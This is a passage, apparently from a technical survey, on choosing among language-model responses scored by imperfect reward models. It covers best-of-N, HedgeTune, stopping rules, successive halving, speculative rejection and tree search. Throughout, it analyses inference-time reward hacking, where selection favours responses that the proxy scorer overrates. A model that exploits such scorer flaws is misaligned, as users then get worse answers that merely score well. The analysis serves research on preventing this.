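With OASST, pessimism prevented a loss but rarely gained much. With ArmoRM, best-of-N matched or beat pessimism, and clearly beat it for Mistral-7B. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, since Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but did not tune N for best-of-N. They attribute the close results to the right-or-wrong scoring, which also favors best-of-N in theory. On one problem they examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so a large N was safe there.

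### Finding the turning point

A designer with trusted labels can instead look for the N at which quality peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. The highest of N percentiles has density N·u^(N−1), so if q(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

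V(N) = ∫ q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

The turning point is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

∫ q(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates q from responses with both proxy and true scores and solves this equation numerically.

For the 1% defect, let quality equal the percentile up to 0.99 and zero above it. Then V(N) is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1), which peaks at 0.81 when N is about 10. It falls to 0.51 at N = 64 and to less than 0.01 at N = 512. More generally, if a share δ of responses is defective, the peak is near N = 1/√δ, well below the pool size at which a defective response becomes likely. With δ = 0.1%, the best N is about 31.

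HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. The designer can keep N large and lower λ until average quality peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues state that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. That is true if quality rises and then falls with the score, but not in general. Suppose responses are correct only between the 40th and 90th percentiles of the score and in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 50% with one candidate, 67% with 3, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove the correct statement, that V(N) can't have more turning points than q(u). A designer should therefore plot the whole curve rather than rely on a single solution of the equation. This takes no extra generation,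 because 256 labeled responses to a question are enough to calculate the average result of best-of-N for every N up to 256, but not beyond.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and reversed the relation between proxy score and quality among the top scorers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher expected quality than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 candidates. They then trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a reference model, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning N or λ recovered the peak. Where the small model disagreed with the reference from the start, the best setting was to ignore the small model's scores. As in the work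 of Gao and colleagues, "true" quality here is another reward model's score, so the experiment can't detect errors that both models share.

Tuning also picks one setting based on average performance over many prompts, although the best N may be 5 for one prompt and 500 for another. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) sets the level of caution separately for each prompt. It estimates how heavy the upper tail of the proxy scores is, then uses something close to soft best-of-N when the tail is light and something close to InferenceTimePessimism when it is heavy. This requires no labels, but one can't tell from the scores alone whether the top 1% of candidates are worthless or excellent.

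### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it doesn't distinguish between unusual responses that the scorer is likely to misjudge and those that are simply better. Their method, called caution, lowers the score of each response individually. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's predictions are worse for unfamiliar responses, so the adjusted score is

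score − λ × (prediction error)

Training the network requires prompts and generated responses but no labels of quality.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, OASST as the scorer and up to 512 candidates. They trained the network only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

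| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with N as monotonic, although their results include a drop of 1.5 percentage points from the peak. On the other two datasets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model. Caution thus reduced the damage from a bad reward model, but a designer would need labels to discover that the model was making results worse.

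Accuracy also depends on which features the network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues trained it to predict the outputs of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% rather than 81.0%, with the same penalty strength. A network that predicted the reward model's features more accurately was no better at selecting responses, apparently because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

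Some of the benefit of caution may come from penalizing answers with bad formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required answer line. Caution is less suited to mistakes that the language model makes often. More than half of the solutions to the tournament problem ended at the wrong answer, 576, so a solution with that mistake would look familiar.

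### Deciding when to stop

A fixed N wastes compute when an early response already scores well. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the choice as a Pandora's-box problem, an economic model in which each box has an opening cost and contains a random prize. Here each box is a response, and its prize is the proxy score. If the distribution of scores is known and each response costs c, the optimal rule finds the threshold z at which

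average of max(score − z, 0) = c

and stops at the first response that scores at least z. Below that threshold, the expected gain from one more response exceeds its cost.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so the method estimates an upper limit for z from the scores so far and stops generating when the best score exceeds that limit. On two sets of chat prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses on average. *BEACON* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same trade-off, updating its estimate of the score distribution after each response.

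Both rules maximize the best proxy score minus the cost of generation. In the example with 1% worthless responses and the other scores spread evenly, the optimal rule behaves as follows:

| Cost per response, on the score scale | Average number of responses | Chance of returning a worthless one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0005 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.00005 | 71 | 71% |

As compute gets cheaper, the threshold z rises and the results get worse, even though the rule is optimal for the proxy at every price. The equation for z is the same as the one for the cutoff in InferenceTimePessimism, with c in place of β. But β should reflect how reliable the scorer is, and cheaper compute doesn't improve that.

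Generating one response at a time also keeps the user waiting. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use at most two batches. Their rule maximizes the percentile of the best proxy score minus a charge for each response and for each second of delay. If the best response so far is at percentile u, a second batch of N₂ responses is expected to raise that percentile by

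(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N₂+1))/(N₂ + 1)

When the best response so far is at the 90th percentile of reward scores (u = 0.9), generating eight more raises u by 0.032 on average. The system generates the second batch only if this gain is worth more than the predicted compute and delay. It predicts the delay from the time the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is slow. In simulations, this rule reached the same reward as best-of-N with a lower combined total of compute and delay. But a worthless response that gets the top score is also at the highest percentile, so the rule would stop there regardless of server load.

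The same issue arises when a system divides its compute among several prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts, where 95% of responses to one and 5% of responses to the other earn a reward of 1. Drawing 25 responses for each gives an expected total reward of 1.72. Drawing 10 for each and moving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has not yet earned a reward raises the total to 1.87. Suppose that on each prompt, 1% of all responses earn the reward by mistake. The method then sends the extra compute to the hard prompt, where 20% of the rewarded responses are mistakes, compared with about 1% on the easy prompt.

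A stopping rule can also be based directly on true quality. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), the search ends only when a trusted but resource-intensive check confirms a response. The optimal rule checks a response if its score implies a probability of success above a fixed threshold, and discards it otherwise. A worthless response with a high score therefore wastes one check, and the search continues.

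## Cutting candidates before they are finished

Best-of-N generates every response in full, including those that go wrong in the first paragraph. A system can avoid much of that generation by scoring responses while they are still short and dropping the weak ones. It can then use the saved tokens to start more responses. However, the scorer has to evaluate responses before their endings are written.

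Successive halving cuts unfinished candidates in rounds. It generates, say, the first 128 tokens of every candidate, scores the partial outputs, drops the worse half, and continues the rest to 256 tokens before scoring again. The cuts follow the same pattern as in sequential halving, but each new score replaces the previous one instead of being averaged with it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore doesn't apply, and a guarantee requires some other assumption about how scores behave.

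### Scores that settle

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) addresses the problem of choosing settings for training a machine-learning model. Each candidate is one combination of settings, each pull trains that model a little longer, and the score is its current error on held-out data. The error can jump around during training. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each candidate's scores eventually settle to a limit and don't depend on how pulls are allocated.

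For responses, let sᵢ(t) be the score of candidate i after t tokens and mᵢ its final proxy score. The envelope γ(t) is the smallest function that never increases and satisfies

|sᵢ(t) − mᵢ| ≤ γ(t) for every candidate i and every length t

If the final scores of two candidates differ by more than 2γ(t), their scores at length t already put them in the same order. If γ is 0.20 at 128 tokens and 0.05 at 512, this holds at 128 tokens for candidates whose final scores differ by more than 0.40, and at 512 tokens for those whose final scores differ by more than 0.10.

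Number the n candidates by final score, best first, and let Dᵢ be the distance from m₁ down to mᵢ. Write γ⁻¹(x) for the first length at which the envelope is no wider than x. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving returns the candidate with the highest final score whenever the total budget B exceeds

2·⌈log₂n⌉ · max over i ≥ 2 of i·(1 + γ⁻¹(Dᵢ/2))

The proof considers one round, with k candidates remaining. The round can drop the best one only if about k/2 others score above it. At least one of those, candidate i, must rank below the top half by final score, so k is less than 2i. By then each remaining candidate has received at least B/(k·⌈log₂n⌉) tokens, rounded down, which is more than γ⁻¹(Dᵢ/2) when the budget meets the condition. At that length the envelope is too narrow for candidate i to score above the best one. The argument doesn't use probability, so halving is certain to succeed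 whenever the budget meets the condition.

How much halving saves over uniform allocation depends on the pool. Jamieson and Talwalkar find that when final scores are evenly spaced and the envelope shrinks roughly as 1/t, the budget sufficient for halving grows as 4n·log₂n, while uniform allocation may need n². For 64 candidates, halving's budget is 1,536 and uniform allocation's is 4,096, in the same relative units. For eight candidates, the budgets are 96 and 64, so the theorem does not guarantee a saving in a small pool.

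Halving also needs few scores, about 2n in total, whereas LUCB needs a new one after every pull. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, LUCB needed the fewest training steps, but halving finished sooner because computing the scores took so long.

Halving runs without knowing γ, but without γ nobody can tell from the scores whether the budget was large enough. A score that has been flat for 500 tokens may jump at the next one. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that, without a known envelope, no algorithm can rule a candidate out or confirm that one is best. Text is slightly easier because a finished response has a final score, but the scores that dropped candidates would have reached remain unknown.

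### The error that waiting doesn't remove

The limit in this theorem is the final proxy score, mᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢ. Cutting later shrinks the difference between partial and final scores but does not change bᵢ. Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove that when the budget is too small for this theorem, the returned candidate's final score is still within 2·⌈log₂n⌉·γ(t₁) of the highest, where t₁ is the length that every candidate reaches in the first round. The loss in true quality can exceed this bound by 2L.

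In World 1, B is worse than A but has the higher long-run score. An early cut might keep A because its opening happens to look good, but a cut at the very end always keeps B. Waiting therefore makes it more likely that the worse candidate is kept here, as does collecting more ratings of a finished text.

A designer who doesn't know γ must still decide how early to cut. Opening many candidates and cutting early suits scores that settle quickly, while a few long runs suit scores that settle late. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids relying on one choice by running successive halving several times, with a different number of starting candidates each time. In the paper's example, the most aggressive run starts with 81 hyperparameter settings, trains each for one unit, and keeps a third after each round until one remains and has been trained for 81 units. The least aggressive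 run trains five settings for the full 81 units. Hyperband returns the best result from all the runs and uses about five times the compute of one.

In a test on a small image-recognition network, the second most aggressive run worked best and Hyperband did nearly as well. On two of three harder image datasets, repeating the most aggressive run beat every other method. Hyperband's hedge therefore wastes some compute when early scores are already informative.

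Hyperband also protects only against a slow envelope, where partial scores take a long time to approach their final values. Suppose the candidates were responses, and 1% of them were worthless but received the highest possible score. A run that starts with 81 responses would include at least one of these 56% of the time, and a run that starts with five would include one only 5% of the time. Because Hyperband compares the runs by score, the smaller run can't prevent it from selecting a worthless response from the larger one.

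### Speculative rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, applied early cutting to best-of-N with ordinary reward models. Their method lets the graphics processor's memory decide when to cut:

1. Start so many responses, perhaps 5,000, that the processor would run out of memory long before they finished.
2. Write all of them in parallel until memory is nearly full.
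3. Score each partial response with the reward model.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α, which frees memory, and continue the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining response has ended, then return the one with the highest final score.

In the motivating example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to a request for help with stealing from a bank account, and a reward model scored each one at 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final score, a refusal, scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 when finished. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same refusal. The real method drops a fixed fraction of responses instead, because nobody can know this threshold until the responses are finished.

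Dropping a fixed fraction of candidates works even with fairly crude partial scores, provided the pool is large. If partial and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 responses falls in the bottom half at the first cut only about 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 15%. Sun and colleagues found positive correlations within individual prompts on a sample of 100. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens and the final reward. This figure is somewhat inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical.

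Another difficulty is that the final scores of short responses that have already ended are compared with the partial scores of longer ones. The winning refusal gained more than five points between 256 tokens and its end, so a mediocre response that finished early could have outranked it at the cut. The memory limit is also unrelated to the envelope. On a processor with more memory, the cut would come later, whether or not the scores had settled.

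In Sun and colleagues' main result, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one in similar time. The comparison uses proxy scores, and part of the advantage may come from software, because the researchers built an efficient generation system for speculative rejection but used a standard library function for best-of-N.

The one check beyond the reward model used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the chosen responses with those from best-of-120. The table shows how often the chosen responses won.

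| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

The gains in reward therefore carried over to a second judge, GPT-4-Turbo. With Mistral-7B, though, speculative rejection fell short of best-of-3,840. Its 14-point lead with Llama-3-8B is hard to attribute to extra candidates, because best-of-N had barely improved with that model beyond 480 candidates. GPT-4-Turbo is also a proxy, so this comparison can't detect any bias it might share with the reward model, such as a preference for confident phrasing.

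### Early rejection since 2025

More recent experiments use problems with known answers, so they measure true quality directly. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* scores candidates at every step of a search, after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and drops the weaker ones before they complete it. The paper proves that the risk of dropping the best candidate falls exponentially as the gap in expected partial scores grows relative to the noise. But the proof assumes that expected partial scores rank candidates in the same order as expected final scores, so it does not cover early bias strong enough to change the ranking.

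The paper reports 1.4 to 9 times less computation without loss of performance. Its accuracy figures are less uniform. These are for MATH-500, with 4 or 64 candidates per step:

| Cut within each step | Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | Qwen2.5-3B, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| After 32 tokens | 39.6% | 47.2% | 45.9% | 55.6% |
| After 64 tokens | 42.0% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
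| After 128 tokens | 45.5% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 66.1% |

Cutting after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in all four columns, although partial and full scores were already correlated at about 0.78. Cutting after 128 tokens lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly and raised Qwen's, and with 64 candidates it reduced Qwen's computation by 64%. The paper attributes Qwen's gains to early cuts making room for new attempts. Later cuts sometimes lowered accuracy more than earlier ones. On SAT-MATH, a set of exam questions, Llama with a smaller reward model and 64 candidates scored 45.6% without early cuts, 44.6% with cuts after 64 tokens and 39.5% with cuts after 128.

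Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) isolate the quality of the early signal in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. They start 64 solutions to each problem, keep eight at 2,048 tokens, and compare the average accuracy of those eight with that of all 64. Random pruning would leave the average unchanged, so a lower average means the signal favored wrong solutions. The experiments covered four language models and five benchmarks.

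| Signal used to prune | Comparisons in which survivors were less accurate than the full pool |
|---|---|
| Similarity between solutions | 11 of 20 |
| A separately trained judge | 8 of 16 |
| The model's own confidence | 6 of 20 |
| A predictor trained on the model's internal states | 0 of 20 |

Many of the shortfalls are smaller than a percentage point and could be due to chance. But a separate judge, the signal most like an ordinary scorer, did no better than random pruning in half its comparisons.

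The predictor in the last row is STOP, the method Bi and colleagues propose. To train it, they have the model continue each opening many times, for example 32, and record the share of continuations that reach the right answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on recent Harvard–MIT tournament problems, token use fell by 76%, and the eight survivors chosen by STOP were right 52.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the full pool and 45.4% for survivors chosen by the separate judge.

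STOP learns to predict whether the finished answer is correct, so its pruning decisions don't depend on the final proxy score or the bᵢ it contains. The predictor still makes errors, and training it this way requires a trusted check that can label finished answers. Essays and advice have no such check, so a predictor for them would usually learn from a reward model and inherit its bias.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, also learn from checked answers. They train a small network to score each reasoning step from the model's internal state at the end of that step, and the system drops the solution with the lowest average score whenever memory fills up. When Qwen3-4B started 64 solutions to each tournament problem, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 57.9% for a majority vote over 64 finished solutions, and the time per problem fell from 2,055 to 856 seconds.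 A rival method that stops solutions with low confidence generated fewer tokens but took 1,313 seconds because many solutions had to wait for memory, so token counts alone can be a misleading measure of a schedule's speed. The network's scores also weight the final vote, so a wrong solution that the network overrates survives the cuts and then gets more weight in the vote.

Instead of ranking candidates against one another, a system can ask whether continuing one is worth its price. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, train a forecaster that predicts the chance ψ(t) of a correct answer after t more tokens. The system continues if, for some t,

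ψ(t)·(1 − R) > λt

where R is the estimated quality of the best answer so far and λ the price of a token. Suppose ψ is 0.3 for another 2,048 tokens, which cost 0.08 on the same scale. With R = 0.6, the expected gain is 0.12 and the response continues. With R = 0.8, it is 0.06 and the response stops. For one model, this rule used 26% less compute than fixed length limits at the same accuracy. Zabounidis and colleagues note that the forecaster is sometimes overconfident, which wastes tokens. Overestimating R is worse for true quality, because a wrong answer rated 0.95 would stop nearly every other attempt.

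A designer can also avoid partial scores by completing each opening a few times. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, fit a normal curve to the highest rewards from each opening, predict the best reward that many more completions would produce, and spend the remaining budget on the most promising opening. This removes the error from scoring unfinished text, but the method still seeks the highest proxy score. Suppose the rewards for completions of opening A equal their true quality, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Completions of opening B have a mean quality of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, but independent, zero-mean scoring error raises the standard deviation of their rewards to 0.7. With 100 completions, the expected best reward is 2.25 for A and 2.56 for B, so the method chooses B. The expected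 true quality of the highest-scoring completion is 2.25 for A but only 1.70 for B.

Another response to unreliable partial scores is to make the cuts reversible. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) keep earlier openings in a pool from which the search can resume, and report higher accuracy for the same number of tokens than methods that discard them. The search can then return to a candidate that once scored too low by chance, but it will probably still take a long time to return to one that the scorer underrates at every length.

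### 64 finished responses or 200 started

Early cutting lets a system examine more candidates for the same price. Suppose a full response has 1,024 tokens. Finishing 64 of them takes 65,536 tokens. Starting 200 and halving the pool at 128, 256 and 512 tokens takes slightly less:

| Tokens per candidate | Candidates still writing | Tokens written in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 128 | 200 | 25,600 |
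| 128 to 256 | 100 | 12,800 |
| 256 to 512 | 50 | 12,800 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 25 | 12,800 |

The total is 64,000. However, if the scorer starts from the beginning each time, it processes 102,400 tokens instead of 65,536. At GPT-OSS-20B's prices, the schedule with early cuts costs about 11% more overall.

Suppose again that 1% of responses are worthless but can get the top score. The chance of returning one depends on when the scorer overrates it.

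| When the scorer overrates the 1% | 64 finished | 200 started, 25 finished |
|---|---|---|
| From the first cut to the end | 47% | 87% |
| Only when they are finished | 47% | 22% |
| Only while they are unfinished | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, worthless responses survive every cut, so the risk depends on all 200 starts. In the second, their partial scores look ordinary, so the cuts remove them as often as any other response. The risk then depends only on the 25 finished candidates, and early cutting more than halves it. In the last row, worthless responses take up about two of the 25 finished places but are not selected.

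By the same arithmetic, early cutting can help. On a hard problem where 1% of responses are correct, it raises the chance of returning a correct answer from 47% to 87% if the scorer recognizes correct responses from the first cut onward. If the scorer recognizes them only when they are finished, the chance falls to 22%, because the early cuts are random and discard most of the correct responses.

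Real pools can contain both kinds of response. Let p be the share of correct responses and δ the share of worthless ones that outscore even these, and suppose the scorer gives both kinds high scores throughout. The system succeeds if its n starts include at least one correct response and none that fools the scorer, which happens with probability

(1 − δ)ⁿ − (1 − δ − p)ⁿ

This is highest near n = ln(1 + p/δ)/p.

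| Correct (p) | Fools the scorer (δ) | Success with 64 | Success with 200 | Best number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 45% | 71% | about 240 |
| 1% | 1% | 25% | 12% | about 69 |
| 10% | 1% | 53% | 13% | about 24 |

Starting additional candidates helps when correct answers are rare and wrong answers that score highly are much rarer still. On easier questions, the system would do better to finish a small pool of candidates and save the remaining tokens.

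When quality varies by degrees, extra candidates can help despite substantial bias. In the earlier example where quality and normally distributed bias contribute equally to the scores, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.66 with 64 candidates to 1.94 with 200, provided the early cuts never remove the candidate that would have won.

Without bias in the final scores, the corresponding figures are 2.35 for the 64 finished responses and 2.75 for the schedule with early cuts. If the partial scores contained no information, the second figure would fall to 1.97, the expected best of 25 random responses. If a single partial score decided which 25 to finish, its correlation with true quality would have to be a little under 0.3 to match the 64 finished responses. A score with that correlation ranks about 59% of random pairs correctly, near the top of the range Nikulkov measured for ordinary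 reward models at the halfway point. Some of these models might therefore be too inaccurate to justify even a cut at 512 tokens, and this schedule makes its first cut at 128.

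## Repeated pruning inside a search

Successive halving shrinks its pool at every cut, whereas a search refills the pool by copying the survivors and writing a different next step for each copy. The search therefore relies on the scorer for the same kind of choice at every step, perhaps ten or thirty times in one solution.

The simplest such method is beam search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use this version:

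1. Write K possible first steps.
2. Score each partial response and keep the best b.
3. Write K/b different next steps for each survivor, which brings the pool back to K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all b survivors have reached an answer.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the search drops seven eighths of its candidates at every step and never returns to them. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (Zhong, Huang et al., 2026) describes a softer rule, REBASE, which divides the next continuations among partial responses in proportion to exp(score/T). With T = 0.1, a response that scores 0.8 gets about 7.4 times as many continuations as one that scores 0.6. REBASE still drops any response whose share rounds to zero.

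Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every partial response in memory and grows the tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the question and repeatedly moves to the next step with the highest value of

(average score below this step) + c·√( ln(visits to the parent) / (visits to this step + 1) )

When a visit reaches a leaf of the tree, the model writes a new step, the scorer rates it, and the search includes the rating in the average of every step on the path. The second term of the selection rule favors steps with few visits, and c sets how strongly. A step with a low average gets fewer visits but stays in the tree, so MCTS resembles LUCB more than halving.

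### How errors combine over several cuts

Suppose a question has one good path, which survives each cut with probability 0.9. Its chance of surviving all the cuts depends on whether the scorer's errors are independent across cuts or the same at each one.

| Number of cuts | Independent errors | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

Repeated pruning increases the chance of losing a good path when the judge's errors are independent, because each cut is another chance to discard it. An error that recurs at every cut adds risk only at the first. For example, a judge biased against an unusual method will give the path a low score as soon as the method appears, so later cuts add no further risk.

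Repeating the whole search reverses the comparison, making independent errors less harmful than a recurring one. With three cuts and independent errors, the chance that at least one run keeps the good path is 93% for two runs and 99.9% for five. With a recurring error, the chance stays at 90% for any number of runs.

Even a deterministic scorer's errors can compound, because each step adds new text that may introduce a new bias. A second run that words its steps differently might avoid these errors.

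*Mitigating Over-Optimization* separates two ways in which a step can fail. More fully, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) distinguishes the case where the model writes no viable continuation from the case where the scorer discards all the viable ones. As with best-of-N, a larger pool reduces the first risk but can increase the second. Suppose 10% of continuations are good, 1% are bad but outscore everything else, and the search keeps only one. The formula for pools that contain both kinds then gives these results:

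| Continuations per step | Success at one step | Success at three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 15% |
| 24 | 72% | 38% |
| 64 | 53% | 15% |

A poor choice of pool size that costs 20 points in a single selection therefore costs more than half of the successes after three.

### When survivors share a beginning

Copying also makes the survivors more alike. With 64 candidates, eight from each of eight parents, two survivors chosen at random have a one in nine chance of sharing a parent. If selection is random, two survivors trace back to the same early response 69% of the time after ten more rounds and 97% of the time after thirty. A scorer that consistently prefers one opening narrows the pool faster than random selection does.

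Suppose half of all first steps are sound. Eight independent responses then have a 99.6% chance of including at least one sound first step. If the eight candidates left after pruning all share one randomly chosen first step, the chance is 50%. If that step is wrong, later scoring can't remove the mistake, because every remaining candidate contains it.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured this loss of variety in a beam search by Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. They converted different continuations of the same partial solution into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and compared them. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. High similarity is expected among solutions to one problem, but higher similarity also tended to come with fewer distinct final answers (a correlation of about −0.5).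 So the extra continuations were often just rewordings.

Their remedy is to generate fewer continuations where the candidate next steps resemble one another. In one test with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this reduced the tokens used by MCTS from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. The rule doesn't check whether the similar steps are right, so if the model makes the same mistake in all of them, the search still makes that mistake, only with fewer tokens.

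### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently and prunes nothing. They tested the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set with problems at difficulty levels 1 to 5.

The experiments used two kinds of trained scorer. An outcome-trained scorer learns from solutions labeled only by their final answer, and predicts how likely a partial solution is to end correctly. A process scorer learns from labels on individual steps, and predicts whether each step is correct. The experiments measured success by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution was correct.

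For each completed path, the search considered eight candidates at every step. The table shows the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last two rows, the training data excluded the level being tested.

| Problems | Outcome-trained, 1 path | Outcome-trained, 32 paths | Process, 1 path | Process, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
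| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search led in every row with one path but trailed in every row with 32 paths. The deficit was generally larger on harder problems, where a good search should be most useful. On GSM8K, the deficit was smaller, about 10 points for the outcome-trained scorer and 5 for the process scorer. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in the process scorer's training data contributed to its weaker results.

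A simple model reproduces the reversal. Suppose that in repeated sampling, each sample has a 5% chance of solving any given problem, so one sample covers 5% of problems and 32 samples cover 81%. A search raises the success rate per path to 20% on 70% of problems, but always discards the good paths on the other 30%. It covers 14% of problems with one path and cannot cover more than 70% with any number of paths.

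Yu and colleagues examined the problems left unsolved in runs with the outcome-trained scorer, K = 64 and b = 8. They counted a partial solution as valid if the model continued it to a correct answer at least once in 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems, the pool contained valid partial solutions but the scorer kept none of them.

These percentages probably overstate how many failures the scorer causes. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, and each continuation succeeds 1% of the time by luck. With 16 attempts per candidate, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly count as valid. But whichever eight the scorer keeps, there is a 28% chance that none of them will. In those cases, the analysis would record a selection failure even though no choice was better than another.

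Yu and colleagues also replaced the fixed cut with a random one that favored high scores to varying degrees. At the weakest setting, a score of 1 gives a candidate only about 11% more weight than a score of 0, so the choice is almost uniform. It still kept a valid path more often than the scorer's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on each unseen level. The scorer may have overrated bad paths, or the paths it ranked highest may have been so similar that they failed together. The experiment tested individual cuts and doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

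### Which side the comparison favors

Yu and colleagues match the two methods by the number of completed paths. Since the search writes eight candidates per path at every step, it generates roughly eight times as much text. Matching by tokens would therefore widen the search's deficit at 32 paths. It might also erase the search's lead at one path, because that path would be compared with eight samples. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution 57% of the time.

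Measuring coverage, by contrast, favors repeated sampling, because it gives full credit for a correct solution even if nobody has identified it. Coverage is the right measure if a proof checker or test suite can find that solution. Otherwise the system must choose with the same imperfect scorer, and repeated sampling loses some of its advantage.

A search can be slightly more accurate than repeated sampling even when it covers far fewer problems. Suppose repeated sampling covers 80% of problems and the scorer picks a correct solution on 60% of those, so the system is right 48% of the time. A search that covers only 56% of problems is right 50% of the time if the scorer picks a correct solution on 90% of those, which is plausible when most of the search's surviving paths agree.

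### Sequential halving at the root

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists imperfect rewards as a reason additional search can lower accuracy. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that accuracy fell with additional search and reversed the decline without changing the scorer.

Ugadiarov and colleagues started from a form of MCTS based on AlphaZero, the game-playing program. This search weights the bonus for rarely visited steps by the model's own probability of writing them, and commits to a next step based on visit counts. In trees that had led to wrong answers, they found that most visits had gone to a few options, and that larger budgets made the imbalance worse.

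ReSCALE applies sequential halving to the choice of the next step. With eight options and 24 visits, every option gets at least one visit and each of the last two gets seven in total. ReSCALE then commits to the winner and repeats the procedure for the following step.

The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle where you combine four numbers to make 24. Each figure is an average over several search settings.

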